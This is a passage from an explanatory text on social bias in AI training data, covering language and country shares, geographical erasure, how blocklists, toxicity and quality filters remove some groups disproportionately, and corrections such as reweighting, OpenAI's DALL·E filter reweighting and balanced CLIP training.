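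The second list has 592 terms for English but only 21 for Italian, so its totals can't show which language has more abuse. Still, the indexing and searching took less than 0.1% of the computing used to train Apertus, so the computing required is a weak reason to skip such checks.

### Languages

To estimate each language's share of a dataset, a program gives each document a probability for every language. Meta labelled each Llama 2 training document with its most likely language if that probability was at least 0.5, and as "unknown" otherwise. By this method, 89.7% of the documents were in English. German made up 0.17%, Swedish 0.15%, and Spanish and Chinese 0.13% each. Hindi and Arabic were missing from Meta's table, which included every language above 0.005%.

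The "unknown" category made up 8.38% of the data, over four times as much as all the identified languages other than English combined. Meta says that part of this category was computer code. If a quarter of the category were text in languages the program failed to recognise, the share of languages other than English would double.

Apertus has a very different mix, with about 40% of its pretraining data in languages other than English and 1,811 languages in total. A language can count towards that total with very little text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues preserved the "natural frequency" of languages in the web collection they used, and they note that the amount of text falls quickly after the largest languages. Natural frequency is also a target distribution, but it reflects how much people have published online in each language rather than how many people speak it.

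### Countries and geographical erasure

A document's language is weak evidence of which country it concerns, especially if the language is English, and dataset creators rarely state the country. In *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of language datasets from research published through the Association for Computational Linguistics, only 18.2% of the records state which country's people or texts the dataset represents, while 98.2% have information on the country of the people who made it. The 2,447 records with a stated country cover 158 of 197 countries, and 82 of those 158 have ten or fewer records. Because these are gaps in documentation, some of the other 39 countries may well appear in datasets that don't mention them.

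A developer can count country names in the text instead. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, tested whether such counts match what models predict. They gave ten language models openings such as "I live in" and recorded the probability of each of 127 countries as the next words. Because the models had learned from English text, the target was each country's share of the world's English speakers. The researchers called a country "erased" if its target share was more than three times the model's probability, and they measured the total as

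erasure = Σ tᵢ × ln(tᵢ / pᵢ), added up over the erased countries only

where tᵢ is a country's target share and pᵢ is the model's probability for it. Suppose there are only three countries:

| Country | Share of English speakers | Model's probability | Share ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 78% | 0.64 |
| B | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| C | 10% | 2% | 5 |

Only C is erased, so the total is 0.10 × ln 5 = 0.16. Country B falls short by 20 percentage points and C by 8, but B adds nothing to the total because its ratio is below 3. The half-sum distance from a target would have given B more weight. Schwöbel and colleagues used ratios because they wanted small countries to count, and they chose a threshold of 3 for mathematical convenience. They mention that a US guideline on hiring treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as substantially different, which would correspond to a threshold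 of 1.25. B would then count too, raising the total to 0.44.

The team used 955 versions of the opening so that the result wouldn't depend on one phrase. Of the 127 countries, 105 were not erased by any model. Five were erased by all ten: Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda. GPT-2, one of the models, rated "I live in Canada" nine times as likely as "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. The models date from 2019 to 2023, so current ones may do better.

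The most useful result for a data check concerns the Pile, the public text collection used to train several of these models. The researchers counted how often it mentions each country and calculated an erasure of 0.46 in the data, the same as for GPT-NeoX, a model trained on the Pile. When they used the Pile's own country shares as the target, GPT-NeoX's erasure fell to 0.08. The model had largely reproduced the country frequencies in its data, so a count before training would have predicted well which countries it would underrepresent. As in the LAION-400M audit, the close match does not prove that the data caused the model's erasure.

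Economic size may explain part of the pattern. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that the number of times a country appeared in English image captions correlated closely with the size of its economy (0.84) and only weakly with its population.

The method can't assess every country. Figures for English speakers are often self-reported and are missing for much of central Africa, so the study could not detect erasure there. Models also split some country names into several pieces, and multiplying the pieces' probabilities tends to lower the result for those countries. Names with two meanings also cause problems, such as "Georgia", which is also a US state, and "Turkey", which is also a bird.

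### What the counts miss

Counts of identity words don't measure tone. To measure it, *What's In My Big Data?* scored the sentiment of every sentence that contained a term for gender, religion or race. Most averages were neutral or slightly positive, but terms that included "black" were more negative in every collection. The Pile paper had earlier found slightly negative sentiment for most terms, probably because it scored only the words that most often appeared with each term. Even a reliable sentiment score would be ambiguous, because a sentence that condemns a racist attack can contain many of the same negative words as a sentence that insults its victim.

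Counts of identity words also don't show who is speaking. "Woman" counts the same in a woman's account of her own life and in a forum post by a man who resents her. Dialect offers some evidence about the writers. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports how well a small model trained on FineWeb predicted two sets of tweets, one associated with African American English and one with white users. The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity was 247 on the African American English tweets and 99 on the other set. Part of the gap may come from less standard spelling, which is hard to predict in any dialect. Most of the rest probably reflects how little African American English was in the training data, and a search for the words "African American" would not detect that shortage.

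Many texts also mention people without using any identity word. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) identified some of these people in a sample of 102,727 web documents by looking up personal names in Wikidata, a public database that often records a person's gender and country of birth. This works for politicians and footballers, but hardly ever for private individuals.

Groups left off the list are the most likely to go unnoticed. Neither Meta's published categories nor FineWeb's 11 terms cover disability, so neither check can show whether disabled people appear in the data.

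## Filters that remove unwanted data, and whom they remove

Even a group that people often write about can be scarce in training text, because developers discard most of what they collect. Collections of web text usually start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) blocked 4.6 million website domains, then discarded about half of the documents because they weren't in English and 24% of the rest because their quality was too low. Developers have good reasons to remove pornography, abuse and gibberish, but the pages they discard mention some groups more often than others.

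For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) read 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of the data. Some developers use only trusted sources such as Wikipedia, collect pages that Reddit users have linked to, block whole websites, ask people to help choose sources, or apply an internal safety policy that they describe only in general terms. The other three strategies, word blocklists, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers, filter text that the developer has already collected.

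### How the filters work

A blocklist is a list of forbidden words. The best-known example comes from C4, a collection of English web text that Google made from pages archived in April 2019. Google removed every page that contained any word on the list. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, note that the list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting offensive words. When the list is used to filter C4, a mistake removes a whole page instead of one search suggestion.

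A filter that deletes any page containing a banned word would delete a clinic's web page that says "Our nurses can answer questions about contraception and safe sex" if "sex" were on its list, because it checks each word without considering the others. The clinic's opening hours and vaccination advice would be deleted with the page. The filter would keep a forum post arguing that "people like that shouldn't be allowed to have children", because the post contains no banned words.

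Long pages are more likely to be caught. If each sentence has a 1% chance of containing a listed word, a page of n sentences has a chance of

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 10% for 10 sentences and 63% for 100. This may be why C4's blocklist removed only 30 million of 395 million documents (8%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed.

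A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have labelled and scores how likely a text is to be abusive. The developer then removes every text that scores above a threshold. The classifier can take more than one word into account, but it also learns the labellers' mistakes. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which hate-speech detectors were more likely to label text by African Americans as offensive.

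Different toxicity classifiers also remove different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several on the same web text and found that a classifier used for the Dolma collection flagged 2,649 sentences and one used for the Pile flagged 2,155. The Pile classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier did. A third, Perspective, flagged 459 at the threshold the researchers chose.

A quality classifier compares a page with approved sources. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one that OpenAI used for GPT-3, its language model from 2020. They trained it to tell approved text (Wikipedia, books, and web pages popular on Reddit) from random pages in Common Crawl. In training, the classifier gives each word or short phrase a weight, which is positive if the word is more typical of the approved text. To score a new page,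 it adds up the weights to get a total, s, and converts that into a probability:

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

In an invented example, a classifier gives "president" and "election" weights of +0.8 and +0.9, and "my" and "mum" weights of −0.6 and −0.7. A page with "president" and "election" totals 1.7 and scores 85%. A page with "my" and "mum" totals −1.3 and scores 21%. The classifier does not check whether either page is true, well argued or abusive.

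### Comparing the data before and after a filter

To find out whom a filter removes, a team counts each group's mentions in the data before and after filtering, and calculates

removal rate = (mentions before − mentions after) / mentions before

If a filter removes 20 of 200 mentions of women and 40 of 800 mentions of men, the removal rates are 10% and 5%. The filter removes mentions of women at twice the rate, but their share of all mentions falls only from 20% to 19.1% (180 of 940). A team should report both the removal rates and the change in shares, because a large difference in rates can have little effect on shares when the filter removes little text overall.

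Stranisci and Hardmeier ran this check on seven filters. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive and looked for names of people listed in Wikidata, which gave them each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities in Western countries such as African Americans. The first row shows the average number of mentions in a sample, and the others show how many of them each filter removed:

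| | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering | 85,276 | 22,185 | 15,272 | 5,292 |
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase blocklist | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pile toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
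| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality, compared with Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The C4 blocklist and two of the toxicity classifiers clearly removed women more often than men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that all five harm filters did so, but the evidence for Perspective is very weak, since 0.11% of 5,292 mentions is about six. Both quality filters removed men more often. The direction of the bias depends on the filter, so a developer can't assume that one filter's result applies to another.

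Women's share of all mentions, calculated from the table, was 21.5% before filtering, 21.2% after the C4 blocklist and 24.7% after the stricter quality filter. Judged by share alone, the blocklist barely changed the gender balance and the quality filter made it more even. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the blocklist to single sentences, whereas C4's creators removed whole pages, so the blocklist probably removed more mentions from C4 than the table suggests.

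Whether a higher removal rate for women is a fault depends on what the filter removes, so someone has to read a sample of the removed text to judge. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not one of the most common occupations before filtering. Among men, the most frequently removed occupations were largely the same as the most common ones. Removing pornography lowers the number of women in the data, but it can also weaken an association between women and sex that a model would otherwise learn.

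The quality filters were not a substitute for harm filters, because both increased the proportion of sentences that another filter had flagged as harmful. The filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but at least 90% of the flagged ones. The filter based on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the flagged ones.

The study relies on Wikidata, so it misses most private individuals and text that refers to a group without naming anyone. Wikidata also lists more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners.

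### Dialect and sexual orientation in C4

Dodge and colleagues had earlier checked C4 without relying on famous names, by comparing the finished dataset with a version made without the blocklist. They used a program trained on tweets to estimate each document's dialect. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

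These differences are much larger than those between women and men, but the blocklist was not the main reason that C4 contains so little African American English. Only 0.07% of the finished dataset is in that dialect, and judging by the removal rates, the share would have been only about 0.11% without the blocklist. Other causes probably include differences between how people write on web pages and on Twitter, and an earlier filter that removed every page to which a program assigned less than a 99% probability of being in English.

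The team also searched for 22 kinds of identity terms. The blocklist was most likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual". When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these documents were therefore the kind the blocklist was meant to remove, but it also removed many on subjects such as same-sex marriage.

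Only about 31% of the documents the blocklist removed belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web data, and their results support this, because a filter meant to remove obscene and hateful text works poorly if it also removes so much medical and legal text.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

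*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a study from June 2026 by a team that includes Stranisci and Hardmeier, extended the comparison to transgender people. It tested four filters and three guardrails, which are programs that screen users' requests and a finished model's answers. These are the percentages of sentences about each group that each system flagged:

| | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
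|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase blocklist | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT toxicity classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

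The C4 blocklist and all three guardrails flagged text about transgender people more often than text about cisgender people (those who are not transgender), and text about women more often than text about men. The other filters showed little difference, or a small one in the opposite direction. If a developer uses both the C4 blocklist and one of these guardrails, the blocklist may remove text about transgender people before training, and the guardrail may suppress such text when people use the model.

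The study calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they do not mean that the blocklist would remove three-quarters of everything written about transgender people. Across all sentences, the blocklist could even remove a larger share of those about cisgender people. For example, suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each group, and at least one filter flags 200 of the cisgender sentences and 100 of the transgender ones. If the blocklist flags 97 of the 200 and 77 of the 100, its rates among flagged sentences are 48.5% and 77%, close to those in the table. But it would remove 9.7% of all the cisgender sentences and only 7.7% of the transgender ones.

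The published figures also don't quite fit the study's description. If every sentence was flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to 77%. The C4 blocklist probably does remove text about transgender people more often, since it contains many sexual terms and Dodge and colleagues found a similar pattern for sexual orientation, but the size of the gap is unknown. For women, the result agrees with the earlier study, which counted all mentions.

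Some regional results look even more extreme. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1%. The study included regions with as few as 50 sentences, and a rate this close to 100% could come from one repeated advertisement.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence describing how to examine a wart by scraping off a little skin, but the students would have kept it.

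The students agreed on 85% of their decisions, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46, a moderate level. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are probably harder to judge than most, so 88.5% is not a reliable estimate for everything the filters flag. It is good evidence that the filters make many mistakes, though two students' judgments don't establish what a more varied group of readers would keep.

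### What quality filters select

To find out whose writing the GPT-3 quality filter would keep, Gururangan and colleagues used their copy of it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. They then compared each school's average score with census data on the surrounding area. Schools in richer, more urban and more educated areas had higher scores.

Each effect was small. With other factors held constant, doubling the typical home value raised the average score by about one percentage point, and so did a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. The difference between an entirely rural county and an entirely urban one was about seven points. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's location is a poor guide to its newspaper's score.

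An article's subject mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. Doubling an article's length added nine points, and using words such as "I" or "you" subtracted five. These differences resemble those between news reports and personal writing, as expected from a classifier trained on the approved sources.

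The scores had little to do with other ideas of quality. News from unreliable outlets scored about as well as news from reliable ones, and Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored worse than fan fiction. This filter therefore doesn't work for developers who want accurate or well-written text.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten quality and language filters on pages from 10.3 million websites. The researchers chose sites with an "about" page, where owners describe themselves, so they could group pages by who wrote them instead of whom they mentioned. For most filters, they looked at whose pages would remain if a developer kept only the top-scoring 10%, and whose would be lost if it removed the bottom 10%.

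A classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages ranked 43% of game developers' pages in the top tenth and 31% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth. One trained on Wikipedia put about 20% of pages by people who called themselves "mama" or "momma" in the bottom tenth, twice the average. This is consistent with the finding that quality filters remove mentions of men more often. That finding concerns the people named on a page rather than its author, and a dataset can mention many famous women while leaving out much of what ordinary women write.

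A set of rules about length, repetition and symbols, from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 28.3% of pages by organisations and 25.9% of pages by individuals. The rate was higher for organisations partly because many company pages consist of product lists. Lucy and colleagues had expected the filters to favour companies over individuals, since companies can afford editors.

Language filters had a clearer geographical effect. One, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page whose owner was in East Asia as one whose owner was in northern Europe, even though all the pages were probably in English. Some pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that the program wrongly classified as foreign words. The difference for Asia remained after the researchers controlled for topic and length. They found no significant link between a country's scores and the size of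 its economy, so the cause is more likely to be language than wealth.

If a developer adds more pages from a region before applying such a filter, the filter may remove many of them. This is another reason to check the data for bias after filtering.

### Image filters

The usual filter for captioned pictures is CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text match. The aim is to remove captions that don't describe their pictures, such as "IMG_2041" or a string of search keywords. Hong and colleagues studied its use in DataComp, a research project that started with 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web and kept the 30% with the highest scores.

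But a low score can also mean that CLIP is poor at recognizing what the picture shows. In an invented example, a photograph of a bride in a white dress might score 0.30 with the caption "wedding", while a photograph of a Nigerian ceremony scores 0.22 with an equally accurate caption. One of DataComp's cut-offs, 0.243, would keep the first photograph and discard the second.

Hong and colleagues found that the filter was more likely to exclude data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. Some of these groups were already scarce in the data, and the filter made them scarcer, an effect Hong and colleagues call "exclusion amplification". If a group makes up 2% of the pairs and the filter keeps 20% of its pairs but 30% of all pairs, the group's share falls to 2% × 20/30, or about 1.3%. OpenAI had a similar problem with a filter for the training pictures of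 its image generator DALL·E 2.

The CLIP filter also let harmful pictures through. Many images from sexually explicit websites remained even after a separate filter for explicit content was applied. The projects that used CLIP filtering justified it by how well the resulting models did on tests such as recognising pictures in ImageNet, nearly half of which come from the United States. Such a test gives developers little reason to keep pictures from elsewhere.

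LAION-400M went through the same kind of filter, with a cut-off of 0.3. Audits of that dataset therefore can't show whether a group is missing because the web has few pictures of it or because the CLIP filter removed them. To find out, someone would have to run the same count on the pairs that LAION discarded.

### How much to filter

The main argument for filtering is that a model learns from whatever remains. *Towards Safer Pretraining* warns that training on unfiltered web data risks perpetuating toxic behaviour, spreading misinformation and amplifying social biases. There is some direct evidence for the first risk. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* cites 2024 research by Longpre and colleagues, which found that removing toxic text before training made models generate less unsafe text but also do worse on standard tests. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the same research found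 that the filtered models were worse at recognising toxic text. A developer who wants a model to moderate a forum might therefore prefer to keep some of that text.

Filtering can also protect against misuse. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* argues that a model that never learned how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone build one, even if the person gets past its safety training. This is a strong reason to remove a small body of dangerous knowledge, but it applies less well to stereotypes. A model can learn the stereotype that engineers are men from millions of harmless pages, and no filter could remove them all without removing most of what the model needs to know about engineers.

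Some research suggests that toxic text can be useful. Li and colleagues argued in a 2025 study that models trained on some of it form a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in post-training. If that holds for the largest models, the best approach may be to leave more of this text in and correct the model later. But that makes the developer more dependent on post-training, which has an uneven record with social bias.

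The main argument for quality filters is that they improve model performance, and this argument may weaken as developers spend more on computing. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, with and without standard filters (*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, May 2026). Small models did better with filtered text. On the smallest sample, however, models with at least 330 million parameters did better without filters after enough passes through the data.

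The larger models could even learn from damaged text. They did better when Mohri and colleagues added documents with the words in random order than with the original sample alone, probably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

Developers still have reason to filter for now, because filters will save them money until they have far more computing power. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would overtake training on data from a standard filter at around 10³⁰ calculations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. That estimate is a long extrapolation, because their largest sample had 10 billion tokens and the full collection has 240 trillion.

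The study also measured only performance. Its main test was how well the models predicted text from three collections, including C4. The blocklist had already removed much of C4's text in African American English and about gay people, so the test could show little about what a model gains from such text. The study did not measure whether the unfiltered models wrote more slurs or stereotypes. A developer can use the results to argue for looser quality filters, but not as evidence that toxicity filters are unnecessary.

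On present evidence, a word blocklist is the hardest of the three text filters to defend, because it removes many harmless pages and misses abuse that uses ordinary words. Toxicity classifiers removed far fewer mentions of people in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, and developers can adjust the classifiers' threshold. A newer kind of classifier may be better still. The one in *Towards Safer Pretraining* is designed to separate pages that discuss a harmful topic from pages that are toxic, so it could keep a clinic's advice on safe sex while removing pornography. It would need the same before-and-after check as the older filters, because a classifier that estimates a writer's intent can also rate some groups' writing more harshly than others'.

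## Correcting the data, and what this changes in the outputs

A team may find too few women among its doctors because the web has few such pictures or because a filter removed them. Either way, it can correct the data by any of five methods. Here is how they would work on the invented set of 250 women and 750 men, with equal shares as the target:

| Method | What the team does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
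| Collect more | Adds 500 new pictures of women | Costs money, and the new source has associations of its own |
| Resample | Drops 500 pictures of men, or uses each picture of a woman three times | Wastes data, or repeats the same few women |
| Reweight | Counts each woman as 2 pictures and each man as 0.67 | Adds no new people |
| Swap identity words | Copies texts about doctors and changes "he" to "she" in the copies | Suits text only, and can make true sentences false |
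| Add synthetic examples | Generates 500 pictures of women doctors | Brings in the generator's own stereotypes |

Reweighting is usually the cheapest, because nobody has to find or make a picture. Each group's weight is

weight = target share / current share

The weight is 0.50 / 0.25 = 2 for women and 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67 for men, so the 250 pictures of women and the 750 pictures of men each count as 500. During training, the software multiplies the penalty for each picture by its weight, so a mistake on a picture of a woman changes the model three times as much as a mistake on a picture of a man. With a target of 40% women, the weights would be 1.6 for women and 0.8 for men.

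Uneven weights make a dataset behave like a smaller one. Survey researchers estimate the effective size as

effective size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

which is 1,000² / (250 × 2² + 750 × 0.67²), or about 750 pictures. That is a tolerable loss. But if only 10 of the 1,000 pictures showed women, each would need a weight of 50 and the effective size would be about 40. The model might then simply memorise those ten women, so the team would do better to collect more pictures.

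### What one weight per group leaves unchanged

Weights of 2 for women and 0.67 for men balance the whole set, but not the pictures whose captions leave gender out. Those pictures are the best guide to what a model draws for "a doctor". Suppose the captions state a gender for 150 of the 250 women and 150 of the 750 men. That leaves 100 women and 600 men, or 14% women. After weighting, they count as 200 women and 400 men, or 33% women, so a model that copied its data exactly would still draw two men for every woman. To reach 50%, the team has to apply the formula to only the pictures whose captions state no gender, which gives weights of 3.5 for women and 0.58 for men.

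Associations also survive. In the original set, captions mention a child for 20% of the women and 8% of the men. Doubling every woman's weight leaves both percentages as they were, and it raises the weighted share of all captions that mention a child from 11% to 14%. To break the link, the team needs a weight for each combination of group and topic:

weight = (target share of the group × overall share of the topic) / current share of the combination

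| | Pictures | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, child mentioned | 50 | 1.10 | 55 |
| Women, no child mentioned | 200 | 2.23 | 445 |
| Men, child mentioned | 60 | 0.92 | 55 |
| Men, no child mentioned | 690 | 0.64 | 445 |

Captions now mention a child for 11% of each gender. But balancing every combination of gender and topics quickly becomes impractical. With two genders and ten topics, each either mentioned or not, there are 2,048 combinations, more than the number of pictures. Methods for large datasets therefore remove the link between gender and each topic separately.

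### DALL·E 2 and the bias from a filter

OpenAI used reweighting for DALL·E 2, the image generator it launched in 2022 and has since replaced. Before training the model on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, the company filtered out sexual and violent ones. In a post, OpenAI said it set the filters to remove too much rather than too little, because teaching a model something later is easier than removing something it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures broke none of OpenAI's rules.

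To see what the filters did, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data. When prompted with "a ceo", the first produced more images of men than of women, and the second produced almost only images of men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering, which took a few minutes. "Woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. The company suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the filtering classifiers may have been biased.

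The change in word counts is too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen only to 48% of their combined mentions. Perhaps the filters removed an unusually large share of the pictures of female executives, or perhaps the model exaggerated a small change. OpenAI gave no counts for executives, so outsiders can't tell which. A team that checked only the overall frequency of "woman" could easily have missed the problem.

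The simple weight formula requires a group label for every picture. OpenAI avoided this by training a classifier on equal numbers of pictures from the filtered and unfiltered datasets, to estimate which dataset a picture came from. It calculated

weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Pictures of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so each one left after filtering should count four times.

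OpenAI illustrated the idea with a dataset of half cats and half dogs. A filter that removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs leaves two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. An ideal classifier that could recognise only the animal would give each dog a probability of 0.6 and a weight of 1.5, and each cat a probability of 0.43 and a weight of 0.75. The simple formula gives the same weights when the unfiltered shares are the target. Each dog counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the even split.

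The classifier had to be fairly weak, because a very powerful one might learn the filter's exact rule and would then give every remaining picture the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI built a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model so that it would learn broad categories of pictures.

When OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, the model's pictures came much closer to those of the unfiltered model on the requests where OpenAI had noticed a problem. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values.

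But the weights were meant to match the unfiltered data, in which chief executives were probably already mostly men. OpenAI did not try to correct this original bias, which it described as a separate and harder problem. If a filter had lowered the share of women among the 1,000 doctors from 25% to 20%, this method would bring it back to 25%, still 15 points short of a 40% target. Weights also cannot restore a kind of picture that the filter has removed completely.

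### OpenAI's later image generators

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which covers the model's risks and safeguards, reports that the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. This gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, though the card doesn't report by how much. Where a filter removes harmless pictures, changing the filter is a better remedy than reweighting, because the model learns from more pictures of women instead of relying more heavily on the few that remain.

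The 2023 card described DALL·E 3's default people as disproportionately white, young and female. Yet OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reported that DALL·E 3 drew men in 86% of its pictures of individuals. The earlier description relied partly on early users' requests, while the later test used prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". The two results suggest that a single number is not enough to describe a model's gender bias.

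In the 2025 test, the newer GPT-4o image generator drew 79% men, and the share of people labelled white fell from 90% to 67%. When OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times, only 46% of the prompts produced people of more than one perceived gender, up from 35% with DALL·E 3. OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples in post-training.

It is unclear what came of that plan. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, report no tests of bias or representation. The September card describes filters for data quality, personal information and harmful content, but does not mention whether anyone checked which groups the filters removed. OpenAI may have run such tests privately, but outsiders have no newer figures to compare with those from 2025.

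### Retraining image models on balanced data

The most thorough test of balancing comes from Google DeepMind. For *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP-type models, most of them on a billion image-text pairs. These models don't generate images, so the results apply to image generators only indirectly.

The team's algorithm gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and uses it as the probability of keeping that example. The goal is to have equal shares of perceived men and women, and no correlation between gender and any occupation on a list. This required removing about 10% of the examples.

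A stricter version also removed correlations between gender and related objects, such as computers and briefcases, because a model can learn a stereotype indirectly. Even if the data has as many female pilots as male ones, a cockpit resembles machinery, which may appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured representation by showing the models general pictures and comparing the probabilities they gave to "man" and "woman", which should be about equal when a picture gives no clue to gender. They measured association by comparing how strongly the models linked each occupation with pictures of men and of women. Balancing the data reduced both kinds of bias. The stricter version further reduced the overall skew toward one gender but worked less well for occupations, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

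The team also switched some models between original and balanced data partway through training. The general preference depended mostly on whichever data came last, even if that data made up only 10% of training. The bias about occupations changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, regardless of order. A late correction can therefore fix how often a model defaults to men much more easily than it can fix which occupations the model associates with them.

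In a larger test, the team trained two models on 10 billion examples each. It showed them one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. These are the gaps between how often each model chose the man and the woman, for the most biased occupation in each of three sets of test pictures:

| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
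| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender 69% of the time and the other 31%. With balanced data, the split was 65% to 35%. Balancing removed between 12% and 28% of the gap, which is useful but leaves most of it. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call balancing insufficient by itself and recommend using balanced data from the start of training, combined with other methods.

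Balancing the data doesn't necessarily make a model worse. In the smaller models, it made classifying pictures more accurate but finding the right caption for a picture less accurate, mainly because the algorithm had removed many pictures of people. In the larger test, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and caption matching improved too. That test also filtered out pairs whose text and picture matched poorly, and in DataComp this kind of filtering removed some groups disproportionately.

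### Choosing which duplicates to keep

Developers also remove near-identical pictures to save computing, which can change who is represented in the data. In *FairDeDup* (2024), Slyman, Lee and colleagues trained CLIP models on LAION-400M and on two deduplicated versions half its size. The standard method, SemDeDup, sorts pictures into clusters, finds near-duplicates within each cluster, and keeps the one least typical of the cluster. FairDeDup instead keeps the one that best matches the group least represented so far, out of 110 groups defined by combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity.

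The team then tested how well the models recognised 52 kinds of people, such as doctors, in photographs. If a model recognised 80% of the men who were doctors and 70% of the women, the gap would be 10 points. Each cell shows the average gap, followed by the gap for the worst category:

| Groups compared | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine appearance | 10.4 / 30.3 | 11.3 / 34.6 | 10.9 / 29.8 |
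| Lighter and darker skin | 10.0 / 35.4 | 11.2 / 34.2 | 10.5 / 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger | 6.3 / 26.8 | 5.9 / 23.0 | 7.5 / 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | 9.8 / 25.2 | 9.6 / 24.8 | 8.7 / 15.3 |

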